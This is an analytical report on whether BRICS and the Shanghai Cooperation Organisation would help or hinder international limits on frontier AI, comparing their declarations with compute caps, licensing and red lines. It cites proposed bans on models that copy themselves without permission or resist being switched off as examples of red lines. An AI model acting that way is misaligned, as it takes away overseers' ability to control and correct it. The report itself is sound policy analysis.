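# Whether BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation help or hinder international limits on frontier AI

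## BRICS, the SCO and the limits proposed for frontier AI

BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) are two groups of states, most of them outside the Western alliances, whose leaders meet every year to coordinate policy. China, India, Iran and Russia belong to both. In their joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI), the leaders treat AI mainly as a means of development, object to restrictions on access to it, and insist that states are sovereign and equal. Researchers, campaigners and a few governments have proposed international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Observers disagree on whether the two blocs would obstruct such limits or could extend safety rules to countries that other forums do not reach.

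### Who belongs to each bloc

In 2001 a Goldman Sachs economist coined "BRIC" as shorthand for Brazil, Russia, India and China, four large, fast-growing economies. Their foreign ministers first met as a group in 2006 and their leaders in 2009. The group became BRICS when South Africa joined in 2011. It seeks more weight for the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) in the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization.

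BRICS had eleven members in 2025, according to BRICS Brasil's *About the BRICS*, a Brazilian government page from the country's chairmanship that year. The count follows a second expansion, which leaders agreed at Johannesburg in 2023. The six newer members are Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Another ten states are "partners", which are invited to summits but have no share in decisions. They are Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders welcomed Indonesia and all ten partners by name. The opening paragraphs of the 2026 declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), offer partners general encouragement but include no new names.

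Saudi Arabia's membership of BRICS is doubtful. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) listed it among the eleven members in February. Jambi (2026), in *How Saudi Arabia benefited from engaging with BRICS at India summit*, reported that the Saudi foreign minister attended the New Delhi summit that September on the crown prince's behalf. However, *Can India make BRICS relevant*, a commentary by the asset manager Franklin Templeton, lists the kingdom as "considering" membership and describes it as a working participant that has kept its options open with Washington.

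The SCO, unlike BRICS, grew out of border security. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed an agreement on military confidence-building along their borders in 1996, and in 2001 they founded the SCO with Uzbekistan. India and Pakistan joined in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024, bringing the membership to ten. The *Brief on India-SCO Cooperation*, issued by India's Ministry of External Affairs and dated July 2026, also lists two observers (Afghanistan and Mongolia) and fifteen dialogue partners, among them Turkey, Qatar, Cambodia and Laos. According to IPD, an Islamabad institute that keeps a database on the SCO, the Bishkek summit of 1 September 2026 made no changes to the members, observers or dialogue partners. A 2025 decision to merge observers and dialogue partners into a single category has yet to take effect.

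The two lists overlap more than a count of full members suggests:

| Standing in BRICS | Standing in the SCO | States |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | China, India, Iran, Russia |
| Member | Dialogue partner | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Partner | Member | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Member | None | Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa |
| None | Member | Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan |

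Seventeen states are full members of BRICS, the SCO or both. Partners and observers bring the total to 38, counting Afghanistan, whose seat has been empty since 2021. Of these, only China has companies that train models close to the frontier. Most of the others buy, adapt or download AI.

### Consensus, and what it produces

BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The Brazilian chair described it as an "informal coordination mechanism" with a rotating presidency. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a joint declaration.

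The New Delhi summit came close to that outcome. *BRICS reaches consensus on joint statement after marathon negotiations* (Jacob, 2026) reported that Iran and the United Arab Emirates were at odds over the war in the Gulf, and that negotiators worked until 4 a.m. on 12 September 2026 to find common wording. According to sources cited in *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026), the compromise would condemn unilateral aggression by any country and would probably not name one. All the members could sign because the draft left out the point they disagreed on.

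A BRICS declaration records a shared position, and members face no legal penalty for ignoring it. After twenty years of meetings, the group evidently still has no mechanism to keep initiatives going when the presidency changes hands. According to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026), India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed one at the same summit, with a digital register showing who is responsible for each decision, the deadline and the progress so far.

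The SCO is more formal than BRICS, with a secretariat in Beijing, an anti-terrorism office in Tashkent and the legal capacity to conclude treaties. But its decision rule is much the same. Under Article 16 of the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, SCO bodies decide without a vote, and a decision passes if no member objects. The exception is that a member cannot veto its own suspension or expulsion. Article 17 leaves each member to implement decisions under its own national law. Members settle disputes over the charter by consultation, and no court hears them.

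One clause of Article 16 loosens the rule by letting members go ahead with a cooperation project that others have no interest in. Those others may join later. A few SCO states could therefore set up, say, a shared programme for testing AI models without waiting for all ten, but they could not use the clause to commit all ten to a limit. At Bishkek the leaders also signed a protocol amending the charter, the first since 2002. All ten members must ratify the protocol, and the secretariat has published only its title.

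SCO members make binding agreements when they want to. They signed a convention on terrorism on the day they founded the organisation, and in 2025 they signed agreements to create separate centres to counter security threats and drugs. They have gone less far on AI. At Bishkek, the leaders were still calling for a memorandum on cooperation to be signed. The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement on AI is also a political text.

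### A ceiling on compute

"Compute" is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. A compute cap limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model or hold in one place.

Regulators like the idea of a cap because AI chips are physical objects. Few companies make the advanced ones, and a large cluster needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. To honour a cap, a government must find out how many such chips are on its territory and who controls them, report the count, and let outsiders verify it. Verification is hard because the same hardware can serve a permitted chatbot and carry out a forbidden training run on the same day, so inspectors need to learn something about what the chips are doing. Data-centre operators,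 and the armed forces that use some of these sites, have strong reasons to refuse inspections.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California whose researchers regard AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster at that threshold would have to run continuously for several years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why the draft exempts smaller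 ones.

The ceiling is well below what leading developers already use, so the treaty would halt frontier training. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because better methods would let developers train more capable models under the same cap. No government has adopted the draft as its own proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

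### Permission to train or release

Under licensing, nobody may train or release an advanced model without a public authority's permission. The authority needs the legal power to refuse, access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them. Such staff are scarce even in rich countries.

A licence also has to work across borders. People in Nairobi or Jakarta use models that run in data centres on other continents, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled once copies have spread. Each government must therefore either examine foreign models itself or recognise another government's licence. In civil aviation, states recognise one another's airworthiness certificates under the Chicago Convention of 1944, as long as the certificates meet common minimum standards. If AI licences worked the same way, a country with no developers of its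 own would rely on a regulator in Washington, Beijing or London. Governments that invoke sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that all states have the same legal standing, will want a say in the standards the regulator applies.

Among current government proposals, the nearest to licensing is the "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already floated a global AI agreement in September 2026, pitching Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he set out four "guardrails" in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

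- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know of them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent check resembles part of a licensing system, but the outline lacks licensing's defining element, a requirement that developers get permission to proceed. Under the first guardrail, governments would promise a degree of control that nobody can yet demonstrate. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, considers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s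 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The compact is so far only an announced aim. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that have no testers. Britain has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model because its government intends to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part.

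The compact needs other countries as well. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa all sit in the G20, which also works by consensus. BRICS governments will therefore have to take a position on the compact sooner than on the other proposals described here.

### Prohibitions

A red line is an agreed prohibition on a specific AI use, behaviour or capability. The parties need a definition that they all read the same way and a test that shows when someone has crossed the line. A red line can work without a count of chips or a licensing office, so it seems the easiest of the limits to agree on.

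How hard it is to test compliance depends on what the parties prohibit. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch binds governments, and evidence of a breach would be in command systems that no state opens to inspectors. If the ban is instead on models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission, it binds developers, and testers can try to provoke that behaviour in a laboratory. But the parties must first agree on how much help the model may receive, how often it must succeed, and whose laboratory decides. Otherwise, each government can declare itself compliant.

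The best-known campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it in September 2025 as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. More than 200 prominent figures and 70 organisations signed at the launch. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers offered examples, including self-replicating systems and AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of prohibitions to governments. Less than a month before that deadline, no such agreement exists.

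None of these limits is in force internationally. The European Union's AI Act bans certain AI uses, but it is the law of one regional union. The broadest recent text is the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. No international compute cap or licensing treaty has come to a decision, so neither BRICS nor the SCO can have defeated one. Any judgement of the blocs therefore has to be a forecast, based on what their members have written about AI and how they have behaved in comparable negotiations.

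### Blocking, weakening and raising the price

"Hinder" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

The simplest way members of the blocs could hinder an agreement is by refusing to join it. How much a refusal matters depends on the forum and on who refuses. In the G20, one determined government can stop a text. A treaty can go ahead among willing states. A compute cap would lose very little without Ethiopia, but without China it would leave out the largest concentration of AI chips and developers in either bloc.

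Weakening an agreement is harder to see from outside, because everybody still signs it. Negotiators drop the disputed point, as they reportedly did over the Gulf war, or qualify a duty until it no longer constrains anyone. In Rio the BRICS leaders called for AI governance "in accordance with sovereign laws". That phrase does little harm in a statement of principles, but in a treaty article on inspections it could allow each state to decide whether inspectors may enter.

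Governments can also accept a limit in full and demand something in return. In the talks on the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025, for example, countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens want a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Governments were still negotiating the annex on this exchange when the BRICS leaders met in Rio that July. A similar bargain over AI might offer chips, training or finance to governments that accept inspections. This requires more from the countries that supply these things, and it may delay a deal. It can also make the deal last longer, since a government that receives something has a reason to stay in.

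Each of these effects also has to be compared with what the same states would do on their own. India and Brazil would probably ask for access to technology even if BRICS had never existed, and China would guard its data centres even without the SCO. The blocs help or hinder limits on frontier AI only to the extent that acting together changes a member's position or gives it more force.

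## What the two blocs have said about AI

Both blocs have set out joint positions on AI several times. At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, the BRICS leaders issued a Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which is either bloc's fullest treatment of the subject. They addressed AI again in the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026. The SCO leaders covered AI in declarations at Tianjin in 2025 and at Bishkek on 1 September 2026, and their governments also have a memorandum of understanding on it.

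### Access, openness and sovereignty at Rio

The Rio statement has a preamble and 21 short paragraphs, most of which concern who may build AI, who profits from it and who writes the rules.

The leaders wrote that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". A compute cap would mainly affect the right to develop it, because people could go on using existing models but some countries could no longer train the models they want. The number of countries affected depends on the level of the cap. A cap at the level of today's largest training runs would bind China and hardly anyone else in BRICS. The cap of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would bind more countries. For example, it would forbid the United Arab Emirates to train another model with as much compute as Falcon 180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released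 in 2023. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

In the same paragraph, the leaders call for cooperation to ease access to AI technology and "critical components". They do not list the components, but presumably mean advanced chips. A cap that withholds chips from some countries would contradict this clause, but one that requires every government to report the chips it holds and lets it keep buying them would not.

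The leaders encourage open-source development, partly to build skills in poorer countries and partly so that outsiders can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. Outside auditing fits quite well with licensing, since a regulator in Brasília can test a downloaded model without the developer's help, but open release also makes licensing harder because nobody can recall the copies. The leaders also favour specialised models that need few resources. A country content with such models would lose little under a compute cap, but the methods that reduce their resource needs would also let other developers do more within the cap.

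The leaders want public authorities, standards bodies and UN agencies to help write the technical standards on which licences depend, with safety and reliability among the aims. They also insist that nobody use the process to create "barriers to market entry" for smaller companies and developing economies. A safety test costing millions of dollars would break that condition if every developer had to take it. The objection would be much weaker if only companies that train the largest models had to take it, at least until a company from a developing country wanted to train one too.

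Under the heading of digital sovereignty, the BRICS leaders support every country's right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction and to protect its citizens from AI risks. That is a good basis for national licensing, which would let India or Brazil keep a foreign model out of its market, but a poor one for an international licence, because no government would have to accept another's approval. The leaders also warn against regulatory fragmentation, which eleven separate licensing systems would produce, and they do not say how to reconcile the two positions.

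The BRICS leaders said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and that governments should avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs". They promised to work towards two UN bodies then still in preparation, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and an international panel of scientists. This position favours limits that all states negotiate. It also gives BRICS members grounds to object to a treaty that the United States and China draft for others to join, or to an agreement that begins in the G20. But the leaders accept that regional and other frameworks can complement the UN's work, so the objection is not absolute.

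Finally, the guidelines apply only to non-military AI. This leaves out some of the best-known proposals for red lines, such as a ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch. If a compute treaty had the same exclusion, a government could exempt a cluster from inspection by assigning it to the armed forces. The guidelines do not commit members to repeating the exclusion in a treaty, and members remain free to discuss military AI elsewhere.

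### Risk and the "prudent approach"

The Rio statement also contains language that supporters of limits could use. The leaders want "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" and promise to prioritise human supervision and accountability. This is close to the Manchester Compact's first guardrail, which concerns people's ability to step in. Negotiators could derive a red line from it, such as a ban on systems that resist being switched off. The leaders set no such limit, and they gave no test for whether a human is still in charge.

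They also call for independent audits, though only to detect discriminatory bias. Members have therefore accepted in principle that outsiders may examine AI systems. Examining them for dangerous capabilities would require deeper access, often before release, and companies and security services would have more to hide.

In the general paragraph on safety, the leaders treat access to AI as a shared task but leave most of the response to risk to each government. They say countries should "collectively" promote innovation and access, and should address "both immediate and long-term risks" in line with national policies and security considerations. The exception is malicious use, such as fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, where they reaffirm the importance of acting together. On this wording, a common ban on criminal uses of AI would be much easier to agree on than a common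 limit on its development.

In the Rio statement, the BRICS leaders call for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Many researchers who advocate limits fear that humans would lose control of such systems, whereas the leaders warn that AGI could deepen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it is "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". They want ethical research and responsible deployment, with the aim of faster economic growth, especially in developing countries. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva similarly warned against AI becoming a privilege of a few, D'Auria reported on the Brazilian chair's website.

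Whether limits would ease this concern depends on their design. A licensing system that only three or four American and Chinese companies could satisfy would bring about the concentration that the bloc leaders fear. So would a cap that froze everyone in place but let the leading companies keep the models they had already trained. A ceiling low enough to stop those companies too would address the concern better, and in that narrow sense the AGI paragraph could support the case for a cap. But the rest of the statement repeatedly proposes wider access as the remedy, and wider access to AGI would not address fears of the technology itself.

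### Growth comes first in New Delhi

Fourteen months later, the BRICS leaders placed their main passage on AI under the heading of economic growth. Xinhua, China's state news agency, abridged their declaration, and People's Daily Online published the abridgement as *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026). In it, the leaders describe AI as an enormous opportunity for growth and sustainable development. They consider its use for growth and social welfare essential to a fair and prosperous future, particularly for the Global South. They also credit the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the high-level meeting on AI governance held with it, with strengthening international cooperation. The abridgement does not mention AI risk, human oversight or AGI. Xinhua's English report, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), relayed only the sentence on opportunity from the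 AI passage.

Xinhua's abridgement is only weak evidence that the leaders had dropped the subject of risk, because its editors cut a great deal. The longer Chinese version, Xinhua's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), includes a paragraph against racism and hate speech that is missing from the abridgement. The editors also kept the leaders' concern about nuclear conflict but removed the lines on nuclear-weapon-free zones that follow it. They could have removed a sentence on AI safety in the same way. The abridgement is still good evidence that growth and the Shanghai conference were prominent in New Delhi.

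Other BRICS meetings between the summits, and one since, had much the same emphasis. In September 2025 the foreign ministers met in New York and called for AI governance under the UN that respects national policies and sovereignty and gives developing countries fair access to resources, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reported that the ministers again stressed opportunity and access when they met in New Delhi in May 2026, this time in a chair's statement, which lets the host record a meeting's views without every member's signature. In October, members of the BRICS parliaments backed "equitable access" for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

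At the summit, Narendra Modi also asked for equal participation in setting international rules for AI and other critical technologies, and said that the Global South should become a "rule shaper", The Pioneer reported. A government can hold that view and still accept strict rules if it helped to write them. Helping to write the rules would not settle the demand for access, which bears directly on the content of a compute cap.

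### The SCO treats AI as a security matter too

At Tianjin, SCO leaders endorsed an "equal right to develop and utilise artificial intelligence", as quoted in Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation*. They based this on a UN General Assembly resolution about helping countries build AI capacity, so the wording already had support well beyond the SCO. Armenpress' *SCO countries adopt final declaration* reports that they also said they were ready to cooperate on security problems, including AI-related risks.

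The SCO heads of state have also issued a statement on AI, which Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces in English. They propose to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", and to develop safe and responsible AI. They want international regulation to balance development and security. Members may also voluntarily support one another's AI investment projects. Coordinated technical standards could help a licensing system that relies on mutual recognition, but the statement does not specify whether the standards would cover dangerous capabilities or only help products work together.

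The Bishkek Declaration has a shorter but sharper passage on AI. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言* (2026), SCO leaders call for the safe and responsible use of AI. They reject its misuse to deliberately endanger human life and health, or to harm the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of states. The passage comes between paragraphs on online crime and terrorism and those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In New Delhi, the BRICS leaders instead placed AI among passages on industry, trade and undersea cables.

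This passage is the nearest thing to a red line in either bloc's texts, but it still falls well short of one. The word "deliberately" limits the part on life and health to intended harm. It would cover a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen, but not a self-replicating model, which is one of the examples in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The part on sovereignty, by contrast, is too broad. A government could count election interference or an attack on its power grid as a breach, but also a foreign chatbot's answers about a disputed border. The leaders don't name anyone to decide such cases.

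Elsewhere in the declaration, the same leaders object to companies providing satellite internet on a member's territory without permission from the national authorities, which they regard as a breach of international telecommunications law. SCO governments evidently accept licensing when they issue the licence themselves. It is harder to say whether they would accept being bound by someone else's decision.

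The leaders' demands in the declaration also vary in strength. They want a legally binding international instrument on weapons in outer space, and they support a voluntary code of conduct for states on information security. For AI, they stress the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding, which normally records intentions and creates no legal duties. CADE Project's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026) reported that the members signed the memorandum at the summit, though the declaration's wording could suggest that the signing was still to come. Neither the declaration nor CADE Project's account gives the terms, so the memorandum cannot count for or against any of the three limits.

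The Bishkek package included a more concrete plan. According to CADE Project, the 28 documents adopted there included a concept for regional data centres, shared computing capacity and an AI industry within the SCO. law.by's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* also lists the concept among the results. Governments planning to acquire more compute have a reason to resist a low limit on it. But a few large shared sites would be easier for inspectors to find and count than many small ones, and members would already have had to agree on who may use the machines.

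Individual governments brought further proposals to Bishkek:

- China announced a centre for cooperation on AI applications with SCO countries, and 100 technology projects over three years.
- Kazakhstan proposed a network of AI centres linking universities, research institutes and companies.
- Uzbekistan proposed a shared multilingual data collection and closer ties with the World AI Cooperation Organization, the new Shanghai-based body.
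- Pakistan, which chairs the SCO until 2027, proposed a framework for "sovereign" AI infrastructure and its governance.

Almost all of these are plans for building and using AI. Pakistan's is the most likely to produce rules, and its stated focus is responsible and inclusive development.

### The clauses set against the three limits

In the comparison below, a clause "helps" a limit if a supporter could cite it in a negotiation, and "obstructs" it if an opponent could. These labels do not depend on whether anyone would cite the clause.

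| Clause | Compute cap | Licensing | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country's right to develop AI (Rio, Tianjin) | Obstructs a low ceiling | Obstructs a licence that a foreign regulator can refuse | No direct bearing |
| Access to "critical components" (Rio) | Obstructs a cap that relies on withholding chips | No direct bearing | No direct bearing |
| Open-source development (Rio) | No direct bearing | Helps outside testing, obstructs control after release | Obstructs enforcement, since users can alter an open model |
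| No standards that bar market entry (Rio) | No direct bearing | Obstructs costly tests for small developers | No direct bearing |
| National regulatory frameworks (Rio) | Obstructs foreign inspection | Helps national licences, obstructs a shared one | Obstructs a common test for breaches |
| UN at the centre (Rio) | Obstructs a treaty among a few powers | Obstructs a club of regulators | Helps a ban open to all states |
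| Non-military AI only (Rio) | Leaves out military clusters | Leaves out military models | Leaves out weapons and nuclear command |
| Human authority and oversight (Rio) | No direct bearing | Helps | Helps |
| "Immediate and long-term risks" (Rio) | Helps slightly, but each state chooses its response | Helps, mainly at national level | Helps, most clearly on malicious use |
| "Prudent approach" to AGI (Rio) | Helps a ceiling that stops everyone, obstructs one that preserves a lead | Obstructs if only a few companies qualify | No direct bearing |
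| AI as an opportunity for growth (New Delhi) | No direct bearing | No direct bearing | No direct bearing |
| Coordinated rules and standards (SCO statement on AI) | No direct bearing | Helps | Helps slightly |
| No deliberate misuse against life or sovereignty (Bishkek) | No direct bearing | No direct bearing | Helps, for intended harm |
| Regional computing capacity (Bishkek) | Obstructs a low ceiling, may make counting easier | No direct bearing | No direct bearing |

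Of the three kinds of limit, a compute cap has the weakest support in the blocs' texts. Governments could cite the clauses on development, components and national rules to object to it, and the passage that best supports it, a paragraph on AGI, was written with a different concern in mind. The texts are more evenly balanced on licensing, because governments that defend their right to regulate would find it awkward to oppose regulation in principle. Red lines have the most support and the fewest obstacles, but the support is mainly for bans on certain uses of AI. Only general language about oversight and risk supports bans on model capabilities, the kind that most concerns frontier developers.

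In the Rio statement, the leaders neither endorse nor reject a compute cap, an international licence for advanced models or a list of red lines. The passages on AI quoted here from Tianjin and Bishkek do not mention these measures either, nor does Xinhua's abridgement from New Delhi. The Rio statement also has no threshold above which a model needs special treatment, no duty to test models before release and no system for reporting incidents.

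The BRICS leaders met in Rio, and the SCO leaders in Tianjin, before the Global Call and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty appeared in the autumn of 2025, so they cannot have been rejecting those proposals, although caps and licences were already familiar ideas. Both proposals had been public for most of a year by the time of the Bishkek summit. The SCO leaders could have adopted the campaign's language there but used their own, which is mild evidence of indifference and well short of a refusal.

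### How much weight consensus language can bear

If a clause appears in a BRICS or SCO declaration, no member objected strongly enough to block it, though some may not have wanted it. A missing clause is harder to interpret, since one government may have vetoed it or nobody may have thought to propose it. The declarations are therefore better evidence of what members agree on than of the limits any one of them would accept.

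*Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence* describes this shared ground as an "overlapping consensus", a term from political philosophy for agreement among parties who have different reasons for it. According to the paper, the members regulate AI differently at home but are brought together by a common interest in digital sovereignty and in resisting technological hegemony. If that is right, the agreement should hold while it stays general but could break down once it becomes specific. China, which has its own frontier developers, and Ethiopia, which has none, can both support a right to develop AI, but a treaty that set a numerical limit would restrict China far more than Ethiopia.

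Readers tend to give single words in these documents too much weight. The Rio summit produced two versions of the same sentence. The AI statement refers to a "more equitable" future and to the needs of all countries, "especially" those of the Global South. The main declaration, as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*, has "more prosperous" and "including" instead. The leaders presumably did not change their minds about equality between the two documents. Similarly, the word "deliberately" in the Bishkek passage may reflect careful bargaining or a drafter's habit.

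Access to AI and respect for sovereignty recur in texts that leaders and ministers issued over more than a year, under Brazilian, Indian and Chinese chairmanships. Because members kept these positions through so many rounds of drafting, they would probably defend them in a negotiation. Concern about risk also recurs, in Rio, Tianjin and Bishkek, but the leaders attach fewer demands to it and leave more of the work to national governments.

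The BRICS leaders called the Rio paragraphs "guidelines" and said they remained open to revisiting them. After the New Delhi Declaration passed unanimously, Modi told the other leaders that they were now responsible for turning its resolutions into concrete results, according to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026). Even non-binding language can affect later talks. In Rio the leaders also promised to seek a "common, proactive position" and to coordinate in promoting their guidelines in other international forums. If they keep that promise, a diplomat from Indonesia or South Africa will enter negotiations on frontier AI with agreed wording on access and sovereignty that ten other governments have already signed. The promise will be tested in 2027, when China takes over the BRICS chair and Britain brings its compact to the G20.

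## The case that their positions make limits harder to agree

If diplomats carry their blocs' agreed wording into talks on frontier AI, they could delay or weaken a deal in five ways. Writers on AI governance have supplied parts of this argument, mostly without the two blocs in mind. Each step depends on a premise that a critic can dispute:

1. Governments that treat AI chiefly as a source of growth will want more in return for accepting a limit. The premise is that a limit would cost them growth.
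2. Governments that condemn restrictions on technology will not help to withhold chips from a country that defies a compute cap. The premise is that a cap needs this threat.
3. Governments that insist on sovereign equality will resist inspections and any treaty that gives some states more rights than others. The premise is that limits cannot work without these things.
4. Governments that want the UN at the centre, and decisions by consensus, will hand every state a veto. The premise is that a smaller group would otherwise agree sooner.
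5. Governments that promote open-weight models will make licences hard to enforce. The premise is that their encouragement affects what developers release.

The argument can hold for some limits but not others. For example, a ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch does not involve chip sales or open models, so only the objections about inspection and consensus would apply.

### Growth, chips and inspectors

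A country that is just starting to build an AI industry has little reason to give up growth to reduce a danger that it blames on companies elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the general point that unequal development has left countries wanting different things from AI governance, which makes coordination harder. The paper adds that no systematic international mechanism exists for AI development assistance, so negotiators would have to create a way to provide aid as well as agree on the amount. But governments have agreed on such aid before. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in the early 1990s, after the parties had agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' costs. A high limit on AI training would also probably not require most members of the blocs to give up growth, because they train nothing close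 to it.

A compute cap needs a way to deal with governments that refuse it or cheat, and the obvious one is to stop selling them advanced chips. In New Delhi in May 2026, BRICS foreign ministers condemned "unilateral coercive measures", their term for sanctions and similar measures that lack UN authority. They listed a deeper digital divide among the harms these measures cause, according to *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). A government that takes this view would find it awkward to help withhold chips, even for safety. However, the ministers objected to measures that break international law, so their objection would not cover a penalty set out in a treaty that the offender had joined.

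Inspections create unequal rights as well as bringing in foreign inspectors. Few countries have data centres worth inspecting, and a treaty might let the countries with the most capable models keep them while forbidding others to catch up. Countries have long resisted such arrangements. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) traces Africa's concern with sovereignty to the colonial states, and later the technology companies, that undermined it. In the New Delhi Declaration, BRICS (2026) included sovereign equality in the group's "spirit".

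Yet the leaders accept inspection of nuclear facilities. The Pioneer's *BRICS reaches consensus on New Delhi declaration after West Asia differences* (2026) reports that in the same declaration they expressed concern about attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects them. Governments that rejected inspection on principle would be unlikely to invoke those safeguards.

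### Why a small group can agree faster

If each government had a 95% chance of accepting a given draft and decided independently, two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, all eleven members of BRICS 57% of the time, and all 193 members of the UN about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments influence one another, and negotiators rewrite a draft until the objections stop. But rewriting takes time, and each concession tends to remove some of the content.

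A small group has other advantages. Its organisers can invite governments that already agree, or the few that control most of the chips. Officials may tell two or three counterparts things about their data centres that they would never tell 193 governments. If an agreement needs every government's signature, the last to sign can hold out for an unrelated concession. This is less likely when few governments are involved and the others can proceed without it.

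Frontier AI seems well suited to this approach, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty begins with those two countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, including a partnership of American allies led by the United States. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI safety by themselves in September 2026.

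Two negotiations that began in 1996 show how much the choice of forum can matter. Any state could block a text in the established disarmament talks, so that October Canada invited governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines to write a treaty outside them. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed it. Also in 1996, India proposed a comprehensive UN convention against terrorism. In May 2026 the BRICS foreign ministers were still calling for governments to finish it (*Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting*). Governments have never agreed whose violence the convention should cover. A red line on AI could run into a similar dispute over what counts as self-replication or loss of human control.

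A treaty among a few powers would add to the fragmentation that the BRICS leaders warned against in Rio. They said the growing number of initiatives could worsen inequalities between countries and weaken the legitimacy of global rules, and they wanted members to apply their guidelines through "consensus-based processes". Governments left out of the drafting could cite the leaders' position as a reason not to join, and China could cite it as a reason not to start negotiations.

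The G20 is much smaller than the UN, which might make it a reasonable compromise. In May the BRICS foreign ministers praised it but insisted on its "economic mandate", so a member that disliked Britain's proposed compact could argue that controlling dangerous AI is outside the G20's remit.

### What small groups give up

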